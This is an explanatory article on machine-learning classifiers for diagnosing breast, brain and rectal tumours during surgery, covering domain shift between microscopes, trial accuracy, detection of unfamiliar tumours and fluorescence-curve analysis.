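| Two-photon fluorescence | 2 | FAD, a molecule involved in cell metabolism |
| Three-photon fluorescence | 3 | NAD(P)H, another such molecule |

Each pixel therefore holds four numbers instead of the usual three for red, green and blue. So that people can view the data, the software gives each signal a colour and overlays them, producing something like a stained slide. The researchers call this virtual histology.

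### The laboratory result

The normal tissue came from seven women with no history of cancer who were having breast reductions. The cancerous tissue came from women with invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer. The paper gives the number of these women as 14 in one place and 12 in another. The laboratory microscope produced 42 large images of normal tissue and 69 of cancerous tissue. The image labels came from pathologists' diagnoses on ordinary slides.

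The researchers used half of the data for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing, and kept each patient's images in one group. They cut the images, which averaged about 7 million pixels, into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. A separate network outlined fat cells, which fill much of the breast whether or not there is cancer, and the software discarded tiles that were mostly fat. The classifier then gave each remaining tile a probability of cancer, and the average of these probabilities became the score for the whole image.

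The AUC was 95.2% for tiles and 100% for whole images. Tiles twice as wide gave only 87%, probably because there were too few of them to train on, although each showed more of the surroundings. The network tended to classify normal ducts and blood vessels as cancer because the normal training images contained few of them. It also missed cancerous tissue that was mostly collagen. Averaging over a whole image cancelled out these errors. However, the 100% AUC is less impressive than it sounds, because 40% of about 20 patients is only eight people, perhaps three of them without cancer.

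### What changed in the operating room

Sun, You and colleagues had introduced the portable system a year earlier in *Intraoperative visualization of the tumor microenvironment and quantification of extracellular vesicles* (2018). It recorded the same four signals from freshly removed breast tissue, and supplied 99 images from 22 cancer patients and 31 from seven women without cancer. The laboratory-trained network, applied unchanged to these images, had an AUC of 53.1%.

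A wrong threshold cannot explain this result, because the model's scores no longer ranked the images reliably. Adjusting the scores, as Roschewitz and colleagues did for breast screening, would not restore the ranking.

You and colleagues blame bright ambient light, limited acquisition time and the compromises needed to make the microscope portable. The first two make an image grainy. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel should collect 100, its count typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), or 10% of the signal. In a quarter of the time, it collects 25 and the count varies by 5, or 20%. If room light then adds 75 stray photons, the total is 100 and varies by 10, which is 40% of the 25 photons that came from the tissue. Software can subtract the average stray light, but the graininess remains. Yang and colleagues describe a box over the specimen that keeps room light away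 from the detectors.

The portable laser also produces much weaker signals. For a signal that needs n photons at once,

signal ∝ I^n / (τ × f)^(n−1)

where I is the average light intensity, τ is the length of a pulse and f is the number of pulses per second. The laboratory laser fired 10 million pulses a second, each lasting about 36 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The portable one fires about 70 million, each lasting up to 55 femtoseconds. This makes τ × f about 11 times larger, so at the same average intensity the two-photon signals are about 11 times weaker and the three-photon signals about 114 times weaker. The energy is the same, but the portable laser spreads it over more and longer pulses, and fewer photons coincide.

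The cart had no room for four detectors, so the first portable system recorded the four signals one after another with a single detector. This took four times as long at the same scanning settings, and if the tissue moved between recordings, the four images would not line up. Floor vibrations could also shift individual lines of an image. The portable microscope produced slightly blurrier images than the laboratory one and sampled the tissue at more widely spaced points, which loses fine detail.

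The researchers contrast the network's failure with the ability of people to recognise familiar patterns easily in poor images. The contrast is plausible, but they did not ask pathologists to read the operating-room images. *Label‐free multiphoton excitation imaging as a promising diagnostic tool for breast cancer* (Matsui, Iwasa and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced pathologists could tell normal from cancerous tissue in multiphoton images from 32 patients with perfect agreement, but those images came from another group's microscope. It is therefore uncertain how much diagnostic information the portable images had lost.

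### Training on deliberately degraded images

The researchers could have collected new training images with the portable system, but that would have required many more operations. Instead they made the laboratory images worse, in ways that imitated the known differences:

1. They blurred each image with the portable microscope's point spread function, the small blob that a microscope produces from a single point of light. They had measured this blob and found it 10% wider than the laboratory microscope's.
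2. They added random noise to each of the four signals to imitate room light, using earlier measurements of how that light registered.
3. They shifted pixels and lines at random to imitate floor vibrations.
4. They shrank the images by a factor of four, to allow for the coarser sampling and to make the network rely on larger patterns. They also shrank the operating-room images before classifying them.

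They then trained the network on the altered images with the original diagnoses as labels. Patterns that disappear under blur and noise no longer help it get the right answer in training, so it has to rely on patterns that survive. To separate the effects, the researchers also trained one version on images that were only shrunk and another on images that were only degraded.

| Training images | AUC on operating-room images |
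|---|---|
| Original | 53.1% |
| Blur, noise and shifts only | 60.7% |
| Shrinking only | 69.7% |
| All four changes | 81.2% |

Shrinking alone helped more than the detailed imitation of the portable microscope. Together, the two kinds of change added 28 points, more than the 24-point sum of their separate gains. In the final tiles each pixel covered 4 micrometres, so a cell 12 micrometres across would be three pixels wide. The best network must therefore have relied more on the arrangement of the tissue than on the inside of cells.

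The imitation did not have to be exact. The laboratory images already contained the laboratory microscope's blur, and the researchers added the portable microscope's blur on top of it. If both blurs are roughly bell-shaped, the combined blur is about 1.5 times as wide as the laboratory microscope's, whereas an exact imitation would be 1.1 times as wide. Shrinking the images by a factor of four would make this difference hardly visible.

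### Whether the remedy used the test images

The network did not train on operating-room images or diagnoses from those patients, but it benefited from information about the portable microscope and the room, including the measured blur, the effect of the room light and the sampling rate. A hospital could use the same remedy on a new microscope before its first operation, but only if someone had measured how that microscope differs from the old one. The remedy must be applied before the system is used, unlike methods that correct a system while it is running.

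The test images could still have influenced the result indirectly. The researchers scored all four versions on the same 130 operating-room images, and the paper describes no separate operating-room set for choosing how much noise to add or how far to shrink the images. If they tried several settings and kept the one that scored best on the test images, 81% is somewhat too high. Testing on new images from the portable microscope would show whether it is.

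### How much the experiment supports

An AUC of 81% means that, given one cancerous and one normal image, the network still rates the normal one as more likely to be cancerous about one time in five. The paper gives no sensitivity or specificity for the operating room, so it is unclear how many cancers the system would miss at any threshold.

The AUC was the same for tiles and for whole images because an operating-room image had about 250,000 pixels and shrank to roughly one tile, so there was nothing to average. It is therefore fairer to compare the operating-room result with the laboratory's 95% for tiles than with its 100% for whole images. The researchers had four or five images per cancer patient and could have averaged across those, but they report no result per patient.

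The sample is small. The 95% confidence interval, by a standard approximation, runs from about 74% to 89% if all 130 images count as independent, and from about 65% to 97% if each patient counts once. Images from the same patient tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is between the two.

The change of microscope was probably the main cause of the drop in AUC. The tissue, the cancer type and the physics of the signals stayed the same, and the remedy recovered about two-thirds of the lost AUC by changing only the appearance of the images. But the patients changed too, and shrinking may also have made the network less sensitive to differences between patients. Imaging the same pieces of tissue with both microscopes would be a cleaner test. Yang and colleagues came close when they cut a specimen in half and imaged one half with the laboratory microscope and the other with an upgraded portable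 one. They judged the two systems comparable for detecting visible signs of cancer but did not report running the classifier on the two halves.

In this test, all the normal tissue came from women without cancer, whereas a surgeon has to distinguish a tumour from the healthy tissue around it in the same breast. A network could do well in the study by recognising changes that extend beyond the tumour, but then wrongly classify a clean margin as cancerous during surgery.

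The study was not independent of its equipment's developers. One laboratory developed both microscopes and the classifier. According to the paper's disclosure, two of its authors had also founded a company to sell the laser technology.

### Later work

No one is known to have independently repeated the transfer. Doing so would be difficult because similar instruments are scarce. *Deep intravital brain tumor imaging enabled by tailored three-photon microscopy and analysis*, a study in mice, reports that the developers of its image-processing software could not test it outside their own setups because few other laboratories have comparable microscopes.

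Other groups have tested multiphoton classifiers on new patients. *Quantitative Histopathology Analysis Based on Label-free Multiphoton Imaging for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* reports AUCs of 92% and 100% for the two stages of its model in independent cohorts. These results are encouraging, but testing on new patients alone does not show whether a classifier would work on images from a different microscope.

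The problem extends beyond the Illinois equipment. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards next-generation diagnostic pathology*, write that images of the same slice of tissue can differ in colour and resolution between multiphoton microscopes, depending on laser power and detector settings. Software can convert images from one microscope's style to another's, but they warn that it often works best only on specific datasets. They would prefer laboratories to agree on how to prepare and image tissue. That would reduce avoidable differences, but a portable laser would still give a weaker signal than a laboratory one.

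Software can also check for poor images before classifying them. *Fast intraoperative histology-based diagnosis of gliomas with third harmonic generation microscopy* (2022) combined a noise detector with a classifier for brain tumours and reached an AUC of 77% on a preliminary dataset.

Even if the classifier works, slow imaging remains a practical obstacle. In *Label-free multimodal nonlinear optical imaging of needle biopsy cores*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2022) used the upgraded portable system during cancer operations on eight dogs. Each four-signal image took up to 1.5 minutes, and a typical 30-minute session allowed 10 to 15 images, each about 0.35 mm wide. At 1.5 minutes per image, imaging one square centimetre of tissue would take about 20 hours, so someone would have to choose a few spots to examine.

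## Diagnosing brain tumours during surgery

Surgeons often start removing a brain tumour before anyone knows for certain what kind it is. MRI narrows the possibilities, but some tumours look alike on a scan and need very different operations. Glioblastoma, an aggressive cancer of brain cells, spreads into the surrounding brain, and surgeons try to remove as much of it as they safely can. Primary central nervous system lymphoma, a rarer cancer of immune cells, responds to drugs and radiation, so a surgeon who knows the diagnosis usually takes only a small sample. Removing more would risk harming the patient's speech or movement for little benefit. The two cancers also look alike under the microscope, and Harvard Medical School's *AI distinguishes glioblastoma from look-alike cancers during surgery* reports that this often leads to misdiagnosis.

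### The frozen section

The standard way to get a diagnosis during surgery is the frozen section. A technician freezes a piece of the tumour in a block of gel, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and stains it with two dyes that colour cell nuclei blue and most other material pink. A pathologist then reads the slide and calls the operating room with the diagnosis. The usual wait is 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Near real-time intraoperative brain tumor diagnosis using stimulated Raman histology* (Hollon, Pandian and colleagues, 2020).

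Freezing damages the tissue because water in the cells forms ice crystals, which leave holes and distort the nuclei. This is a common problem in brain tissue because it contains so much water. The slice can also fold or tear. Pathologists sometimes smear a little fresh tissue across a slide instead, which avoids the ice but destroys the arrangement of the cells.

Some diagnoses are hard to make even from a good slide. *Diagnostic yield of intraoperative frozen sections obtained through robot-assisted stereotactic biopsy* describes 87 patients, 26 of whom had lymphoma. Ten of the 26 had taken steroids, which can kill lymphoma cells and leave tissue that looks merely inflamed. The first frozen section was positive in eight of these patients. Of the other two, one had a positive result only on a later section, and pathologists diagnosed the other with inflammation.

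Hollon and colleagues write that many centres performing brain tumour surgery have no neuropathologist, and that 42% of American neuropathology training posts were vacant. They wanted a system that could image fresh tissue in the operating room and diagnose the tumour without a pathology laboratory.

### An image without stain

Stimulated Raman histology images tissue using the vibrations of chemical bonds instead of dye. Each kind of bond vibrates at its own frequency. The microscope shines two laser beams on the tissue, and when the difference between the beams' frequencies matches a bond's vibrational frequency, energy passes from one beam to the other. A detector measures this transfer at each point.

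Spectroscopists express these frequencies in waves per centimetre. One beam has a fixed wavelength of 790 nanometres, or about 12,658 waves per centimetre. Tuning the other to 1,019 nanometres (9,813 waves per centimetre) gives a difference of 2,845, which matches a vibration in fats, so myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, appears bright. Tuning it to 1,028 nanometres gives a difference of about 2,930, which brings out protein and DNA, and therefore cell nuclei.

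The software subtracts the fat image from the protein image to make a third, in which crowded nuclei stand out. The network receives all three. For people to view, the software colours the image to look like a stained slide. *Artificial-intelligence-based molecular classification of diffuse gliomas using rapid, label-free optical imaging* (2023), a later paper on the same technique, reports that its developers did not train on the coloured version.

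Someone in the operating room presses a sample of about three cubic millimetres into a special slide and puts it in the imaging machine. In 2020, an image one millimetre square took about two minutes to record and 15 seconds to classify. Imaging leaves the tissue intact, so the hospital can still send the same piece to the laboratory.

### From patches to one diagnosis

Each pixel covers 0.45 micrometres, so a one-millimetre image is about 2,200 pixels wide. The software cuts it into roughly 400 overlapping patches, each 300 pixels wide and shifted 100 pixels from the one before. For each patch, the network gives probabilities for 13 categories: nine groups of tumour, three kinds of tissue without tumour (white matter, grey matter, and scarring or treatment damage), and unusable tissue.

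The software drops the unusable patches, adds up the probabilities for each category across the rest, and rescales the totals to 100%. If the categories without tumour make up more than 90% of the total, it reports normal tissue. Otherwise it sets those categories to zero and rescales the tumour categories to 100%.

This rescaling changes what the percentage means. In a case that Hollon and colleagues filmed, lower-grade glioma (a slower-growing tumour of brain cells) had 30.6% of the total before rescaling and 83.0% after it. The tumour categories together must have held about 37%, since 30.6 is 83% of 36.9. The 83% means that *if* the specimen contains tumour, it is probably a lower-grade glioma. The final laboratory diagnosis was the same. But the same rule would produce a tumour diagnosis even if the tumour categories held only 11% of the total. The rule is reasonable for gliomas, whose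 cells mingle with normal brain, although it makes false alarms more likely when the tissue is healthy.

Combining the network's predictions for many patches cancels scattered mistakes, as averaging did for the breast tissue images. The network's best accuracy on single patches during development was 86.4%, well below its later accuracy on patients. But combining predictions cannot correct an error that affects every patch, such as one caused by a badly adjusted laser.

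### The 2020 trial

Hollon and colleagues trained the network on about 2.5 million patches from 415 patients, all at the University of Michigan. They then enrolled 302 patients at Michigan, Columbia University and the University of Miami between April 2018 and February 2019. Surgeons split each specimen in two and randomly assigned one half to the pathologists, for the usual frozen section and smear, and the other to the Raman microscope and the network. The final clinical diagnosis served as the correct answer.

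The researchers excluded 11 patients whose specimens were too poor to image and 13 whose tumours the software flagged as unfamiliar. That left 278.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist right | 247 | 14 |
| Pathologist wrong | 17 | 0 |

The pathologists were right in 261 of the 278 cases (93.9%) and the network in 264. The network's published accuracy is 94.6%, although 264 of 278 is 95.0%. The researchers had decided beforehand that accuracy above 91% would count as no worse than a pathologist's in practice. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the network's accuracy runs from about 92% to 97%, so even its lower end is above that threshold.

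Whenever the network and the pathologist agreed, they were both right. This is encouraging but could easily be luck, because if their errors were unrelated, fewer than one shared error would be expected among 278 patients, with about a 40% chance of none. The network was right in 17 of the 31 cases where they disagreed, so siding with it would be only slightly better than choosing at random. When they disagree, it would be more useful for the surgeon to take more tissue or wait for the laboratory's diagnosis.

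Many of the tumours were easy to identify, which raised the overall accuracy of both the network and the pathologists. Meningiomas and pituitary adenomas, which are mostly benign and look distinctive, made up 141 of the 278 cases. The pathologists identified all 141 and the network identified 139. In the other 137 cases, the network was right 91% of the time and the pathologists 88%. When every tumour type is weighted equally, the pathologists did slightly better (90.1% to 89.2%), because the network did worse on types with few training examples.

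The pathologists also had the patients' histories and scans, which the network did not. That makes the network's result more impressive as image recognition, but a hospital would use the network alongside that information anyway.

The trial did not test the important distinction between a returning tumour and the scarred, inflamed tissue that radiation can leave, which looks similar. The network had a category for this tissue, but the trial included no such cases. *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* (Hou, Kondepudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that separated recurrent tumour from treatment damage with 95.8% accuracy in patients from outside the training data. The review comes largely from the systems' developers, and it gives the 2020 trial's accuracy as 93.1%, which matches neither the percentage nor the count in the original paper.

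### Tumours absent from training

The network's categories cover more than 90% of brain tumours diagnosed in the United States. Without a further check, it would assign any other tumour to one of these categories, as the implant classifiers do with an unknown implant. Hollon and colleagues therefore added a check that applies the Mahalanobis distance to the network's features to detect such tumours.

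This distance measures how far a new image lies from the training images of a tumour type, allowing for the ways in which those images normally vary. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new image's list of features and μ is the average list for that tumour type. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number.

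With only two features, the formula is simpler. Let a and b be the new image's values, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between the features:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose that in one tumour type, specimens with more crowded cells tend to have larger nuclei, with a correlation of 0.8. Two new specimens arrive.

| | Crowding (a) | Nucleus size (b) | Ordinary distance | D² | Mahalanobis distance |
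|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, large nuclei | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Crowded, small nuclei | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | 40 | 6.3 |

Both specimens are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second has a Mahalanobis distance three times as large because it breaks the usual pattern, while the first is an extreme example of that pattern. A rule that flagged any specimen with a Mahalanobis distance above 4 would catch only the second.

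For each patch of the specimen, the real system calculates the distance to each of the 13 categories and keeps the smallest. It then averages these smallest distances over all the patches. It does this at seven stages of the network, and a small additional classifier uses the seven averages to classify the tumour as familiar or unfamiliar.

The software flagged all 13 patients with rare tumours, who had nine types between them, and none of the 278 others. However, the sample of rare tumours is small, and a detector that missed one in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time. The researchers had also trained the additional classifier on rare tumours imaged before the trial, so it might do worse on a rare tumour that resembles neither those nor the common types.

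Excluding the flagged patients from the accuracy figure is fair if the system is meant to abstain on them. For a hospital that wants to know how often the system would give a correct diagnosis, the better figure is 87%, or 264 of the 302 patients enrolled.

### PICTURE

PICTURE, from Harvard Medical School, uses ordinary stained slides, mainly to distinguish glioblastoma from tumours that resemble it, especially lymphoma. HealthDay's *Artificial intelligence tool can differentiate glioblastomas from CNS lymphoma* (2025) reports that the developers used 2,141 slides collected worldwide. Harvard Medical School says the work involved five hospitals in four countries.

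HealthDay reports an AUC of 98.9% for telling the two cancers apart, with results from 92.4% to 99.6% in five independent groups of patients. Given one case of each cancer, software with an AUC of 98.9% ranks about one pair in 90 wrongly, compared with about one in 13 at 92.4%. A hospital cannot know in advance which of the five groups its slides will resemble.

The AUC also does not measure how well the software performs on frozen slides, which have holes and distortions that permanent slides lack. *A multicenter proof-of-concept study on deep learning-based intraoperative discrimination* tested another network, LGNet, on frozen slides. It separated lymphoma from glioma with AUCs of 96.5% and 97.2% in outside groups and did better than several of the participating pathologists. Freezing therefore does not necessarily prevent accurate classification, at least by a network built for frozen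 slides.

PICTURE is an ensemble, or combination, of several foundation models, which are large networks that other developers trained on huge image collections. The level of agreement between the networks gives a measure of uncertainty. If they agree, the image probably contains patterns they all learned in training, but if they disagree, it may be unlike anything they were trained on. In the invented example below, five networks estimate the probability of lymphoma on two slides.

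| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide A | 66% | 64% | 65% | 63% | 67% | 65% |
| Slide B | 99% | 20% | 90% | 35% | 81% | 65% |

The average is 65% for both slides. On slide A, the networks' scores are all close to that average, as they might be for a familiar tumour with features of both cancers. On slide B, the scores differ widely, and a pathologist should examine the slide before anyone relies on the average.

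Disagreement between networks is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of safety, because networks trained on the same slides can learn the same shortcut and make the same mistake with the same confidence. HealthDay names two further methods in PICTURE, Bayesian inference and a normalizing flow. Bayesian inference generally means calculating a range of plausible answers instead of a single one. A normalizing flow is a network that estimates how common an image's features are among the training images. It does a similar job to the Mahalanobis distance but can model groups of images whose features are distributed more irregularly.

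Yu (2025), the study's senior author, says in *AI distinguishes glioblastoma from look-alike cancers* that PICTURE flags tumour types it has not encountered so that a person can review them. HealthDay mentions 67 rare types, a much broader test than the nine types in the Raman trial. To judge the risk, though, a surgeon would also need to know how many slides of those tumours the software misclassified as glioblastoma or lymphoma, and how many ordinary cases it sent for review unnecessarily. The developers have released the model, so other hospitals can measure both.

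### FastGlioma and other Raman systems

After identifying a tumour, the surgeon often still has to decide when to stop cutting, and a glioma has no clean edge to guide that decision. Hou and colleagues report that in 30% of patients with diffuse gliomas, surgeons leave behind dense tumour that they could have removed safely from the edge of the cavity.

Kondepudi, Pekmezci and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration*, introduced FastGlioma, which scores Raman images of tissue from the edge of the cavity on a scale from 0 (normal brain) to 1 (dense tumour). The developers first trained it on about 4 million image patches from more than 11,000 specimens, without diagnoses, so that it would learn how such tissue varies. They then trained it on a much smaller set that experts had graded. *Neurooncology* (2026) explains that this second stage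 arranges the experts' grades in order along a continuous scale, which lets the software score tissue that falls between two grades.

The imaging has also become faster. Hou and colleagues report that imaging an area three millimetres square takes about 90 seconds, roughly 12 times as fast per square millimetre as in the 2020 trial. The University of Michigan's *AI Breakthrough Helps Spot Brain Tumor Tissue That Can Be Missed* describes a lower-resolution mode that takes about 10 seconds. At that speed, a surgeon could test several places around the cavity.

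In 220 patients from several countries, FastGlioma had an average AUC of 92.1%. Hou and colleagues also report that dense tumour went undetected in 5 of 129 patients (4%) with FastGlioma and in 31 of 129 (24%) with the usual aids, which are navigation from a scan and a drug that makes tumour glow.

The equal numbers suggest that the researchers applied both approaches to the same 129 patients and counted what each would have missed. The US National Cancer Institute describes the comparison as "simulated trials", but this is only weak support, because the same page also miswrites stimulated Raman histology as "simulated". Either way, the result measures detection and doesn't show that surgeons using FastGlioma left less tumour behind. A trial would still have to show that removing the extra tissue helps patients without damaging their brain function.

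DeepGlioma, another Raman system, predicts genetic changes that define the types of diffuse glioma and can affect how much a surgeon should remove. Its average accuracy was 93.3% in 153 patients from several countries. RapidLymphoma, also a Raman system, detects lymphoma with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 97.8%. Many of its lymphoma diagnoses could still be wrong because lymphoma is uncommon. If sensitivity and specificity were both 97.8% and one specimen in 20 were lymphoma, about 30% of those diagnoses would be wrong, and a surgeon who trusted them all would stop some operations too early.

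Hou and colleagues call the Raman microscope "FDA-approved", whereas Hollon and colleagues called it "FDA-registered" in 2020. Registration lists a manufacturer and its devices with the US regulator, but does not by itself mean the regulator has judged them safe and effective. The microscope's status also does not extend to every program that reads its images. *Shining a light on brain tumors*, a 2026 review, describes the molecular classification systems as still investigational and notes that three of the Raman systems come from a single research group.

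### Why the Raman network worked at other hospitals

The Michigan network made 14 errors in a trial of 278 patients, 125 of whom came from the hospitals at Columbia and Miami, which had supplied no training images. Even if all 14 errors had occurred at those two hospitals, the network would have been right in 89% of their cases. By contrast, the breast cancer network described earlier fell to an AUC of 53% when it was used with a portable microscope.

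The more likely explanation is that all three hospitals used the same commercial model of instrument, which arrives ready to use. Data from many hospitals cannot be the reason, because all the training images came from one. The instrument uses no stain, so the images don't vary with each laboratory's dyes. Hou and colleagues add that the signal is directly proportional to the concentration of the molecules, which gives a pixel's brightness much the same meaning on every machine. The software removes some of the remaining differences by discarding the brightest and darkest 3% of pixels and rescaling the rest.

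The training images did come from more than one type of machine. Michigan had used a prototype before the commercial model, and many of the 415 training patients must have been imaged on it, because they outnumbered all the patients imaged on commercial machines at the three hospitals. Training on both types may have stopped the network from relying on the peculiarities of either.

Selective testing probably helped too. The trial enrolled only patients whose surgeon had tissue to spare, and it allowed exclusions for specimens spoiled by blood, heat or dead tissue. All three hospitals had dedicated brain tumour programmes, and staff elsewhere may prepare samples less well. *Stimulated Raman histology in the neurosurgical workflow*, an account of 108 patients at a European centre, reported that the machine was quick to adopt but that good results depend on how staff collect and handle the tissue.

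No study has separated these causes. Imaging the same specimens on another manufacturer's Raman microscope would show how much the network depends on the microscope that produced its training images. Independent testing would help too, since one of the trial's authors advised the microscope's manufacturer and held shares in it, and three others worked for it. Standardisation also carries a risk, because a change to the laser or its software could affect every hospital that installed the update.

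A standard instrument cannot explain PICTURE's results, because PICTURE reads ordinary stained slides. Its developers instead relied on slides from many places. The results ranged from 92.4% to 99.6% between groups, which suggests that this helped but did not remove the differences between hospitals.

### What a pathologist can check before the operation ends

A pathologist anywhere with a fast connection can view the Raman image that the network classifies, shown in familiar colours. The pathologist should first check whether the specimen contains any tumour. The software can overlay a map of the areas it classified as tumour, normal or unusable. Hollon and colleagues compared these maps with areas marked by experts, dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered together. The average was 86% for tumour of any kind but only 62% for the specific diagnosis, so the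 map is more reliable for locating tumour than for identifying its type.

The pathologist can also look for features that support the proposed diagnosis, such as the whorls of cells typical of a meningioma, and check whether it fits the scan and the patient's history. A frozen section from the other part of the specimen provides a second check. If the patient has taken steroids, a result of "no tumour" or "inflammation" is particularly suspect, whether it comes from a person or software.

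Neither can diagnose tissue that the surgeon did not sample. In the study of 87 biopsies, one patient had a high-grade tumour at one site and a low-grade tumour at another, so a correct diagnosis from the second site alone would have missed the high-grade tumour.

Other questions have to wait for the permanent section, which the laboratory slices from tissue preserved in formalin and embedded in wax. Pathologists then need to stain for particular proteins and test the tumour's genes to confirm the type of lymphoma or glioma. In one of the 87 patients, four frozen sections were negative, the ordinary slides were inconclusive, and only genetic testing identified a T-cell lymphoma. DeepGlioma's predictions also have to wait for confirmation, because a pathologist cannot see a gene mutation in the image.

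A wrong classification matters most when it leads to an irreversible decision, such as removing functioning brain tissue. If the software suggests lymphoma and the pathologist is unsure, the surgeon can take enough tissue for full testing and stop. If the permanent section then shows glioblastoma, the patient faces a second operation, which is a serious burden, but the surgeon can still remove the tumour.

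## Classifying rectal tumours from fluorescent dye

Some large polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel) contain cancer that is invisible from the surface. In the rectum, the last part of the bowel, surgeons can often remove a polyp through the anus. If the polyp contains a deeper cancer, they may have to remove part of the bowel as well. CLASSICA, a research project funded by the European Union, is developing software to detect cancer in these polyps before the surgeon removes them. The software measures how brightly a fluorescent dye glows in the polyp over several minutes of video. A wrong dose of dye or a moving camera can therefore cause it to misclassify a polyp even when every frame is sharp.

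### Why large polyps are hard to diagnose

The diagnosis determines how doctors should remove the polyp. *CEA-targeted fluorescence endoscopy for the detection of high-grade dysplasia*, a Dutch paper, explains that doctors can remove a polyp in pieces if it contains only low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal cells that are not cancer). Any hospital can do this. A polyp with high-grade dysplasia or early cancer should come out in one piece so that a pathologist can check that the cancer does not reach its edge. This is harder and requires training that few doctors have.

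Doctors usually take a biopsy first, but forceps sample only the surface, and cancer often starts inside a polyp that is otherwise benign. Boland, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *Intraoperative near infrared functional imaging of rectal cancer using artificial intelligence methods*, put sampling error at about 20% or more, while CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, CLASSICA's progress report to the European Commission, calls biopsy unreliable for 46% to 59% of large polyps. A biopsy can also leave scar tissue that makes the polyp harder to remove later.

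MRI is no better, with an accuracy of about 50% according to University College Dublin's summary *Demonstrating the efficacy of ML-driven dynamic time-fluorescence curve analysis for malignancy discrimination* (2025). MRI often makes a polyp look more advanced than it is. According to the same summary, a polyp wider than 2 cm has at least a 10% chance of containing cancer, even if it looks benign.

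If the pathologist finds a deeper cancer only after the polyp has been removed, the patient may need a second, larger operation. Boland and colleagues write that these patients may do worse than those who had the larger operation first.

### From dye to curve

The surgeon holds a near-infrared camera in front of the polyp and starts recording before the dye, indocyanine green, is injected into a vein. The dye binds to proteins in the blood. According to *Evaluating clinical near-infrared surgical camera systems*, it absorbs light most strongly at a wavelength of 780 nanometres and gives off light at about 830, which the camera detects. This light passes through several millimetres of tissue, so the camera also records dye below the surface.

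Cancers grow irregular, leaky blood vessels. In the Dublin group's recordings, dye enters a cancer more slowly than it enters the healthy lining, and stays longer. Boland and colleagues show one tumour that the endoscopist had judged benign. It was darker than the lining after 7 seconds, at least as bright after 30 seconds, and still bright after 3 minutes, when much of the dye had left the lining.

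Researchers do not fully understand the biology. On MRI scans with an injected contrast agent, breast and prostate cancers generally show the opposite pattern, filling and emptying faster than the tissue around them. Some attribute this to direct connections between arteries and veins, but Boland and colleagues know of no proof.

To analyse a recording, the surgeon outlines the suspicious area and a patch of healthy lining in the same view. The software divides these into 150 small regions and measures each region's brightness once a second for five minutes, which gives up to 45,000 values. It smooths each region's brightness curve and reduces it to a few features. The invented example below shows the main ones.

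| | Healthy lining | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to peak | 20 s | 45 s |
| Upslope (share of peak brightness gained per second) | 5% | 2.2% |
| Brightness 100 s after the peak | 60% of peak | 90% of peak |
| Downslope (share of peak brightness lost per second) | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Benign polyps also have abnormal vessels, so their curves differ less from those of cancers than this example suggests. The software therefore also uses subtler features, such as skew, which measures how lopsided a curve is.

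Several simple classifiers then vote on "cancer" or "benign". One of them gives a new curve the category of the stored curves most like it. Boland and colleagues argue that because the dye method starts from known differences in blood flow, it needs only about 100 recordings, compared with thousands for a neural network. They also consider it easier to explain to a surgeon.

### What distorts the curve

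*Clinical application of machine learning and computer vision to indocyanine green quantification* (Hardy, MacAonghusa and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 recordings for problems that change the curve even though the tissue stays the same. Thirty-seven showed rectal tumours and 13 showed cancer that had spread to the liver.

One problem was too high a dose of dye, because the camera records brightness from 0 to 255 and registers anything brighter as 255. No rectal recording reached this limit at 0.25 mg of dye per kilogram of body weight. In the liver, whose cells concentrate the dye, even 0.1 mg per kilogram was too much, and the brightness curves had a flat top instead of a peak. The curve in one rectal recording had two peaks, at about 15 and 25 seconds, because someone had injected the dye in two pushes.

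Distance also affects brightness. In one recording, a nearby polyp peaked at a brightness of 209 and the more distant healthy lining at 83. If both had taken 30 seconds to peak, the polyp would have brightened by 7 units a second and the lining by 2.8, even if blood flowed through them identically. The researchers correct for this by dividing each curve by its own peak. In this example, each curve would then rise by 3.3% of its peak a second.

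The correction works only while the camera stays the same distance from the tissue. If the surgeon moves the camera closer late in the recording, the tissue brightens just when the dye should be fading, and the curve looks more like a cancer's. If brightness falls with the square of the distance, moving the camera from 50 mm to 45 mm away makes the tissue 23% brighter. A robotic holder kept the camera within 2.15 mm of its position for 11 minutes, but surgeons usually hold the camera by hand.

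The software can also miss a cancer if the surgeon outlines the wrong part of a polyp, just as a biopsy from the wrong part can. In one rectal cancer, two regions lost dye at about the same rate as the healthy lining, and the cancer stood out only after the researchers added two more regions.

Some differences depend on the hospital. In *Beyond fluorescence intensity*, a proposed reporting standard for the use of this dye in bowel surgery, Chhetri, Bhan and colleagues (2026) write that the signal depends on the injection technique, the patient's circulation, the camera's position, the display mode and each manufacturer's image processing. Comparing the polyp with healthy lining helps account for differences in circulation, because a weak heartbeat delays the dye in both, but it does not help if something affects only the polyp.

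### Early results

In the 2023 study, the software distinguished cancerous regions from others with an AUC of 92%. The other regions included healthy lining, which is easier to tell from cancer than a benign polyp is. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the data into five parts, trained the software on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They divided the data by region, and the 37 tumours supplied 251 regions, about seven each. Regions from one tumour could therefore be in both the training and the test data, which makes the test easier than classifying regions from a new patient.

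The AUC rose from 80.5% when the software used only the first 50 seconds after the peak to 92.0% when it used the first 400. But many recordings ended early, so the software had to estimate the last value for 106 of the 251 regions.

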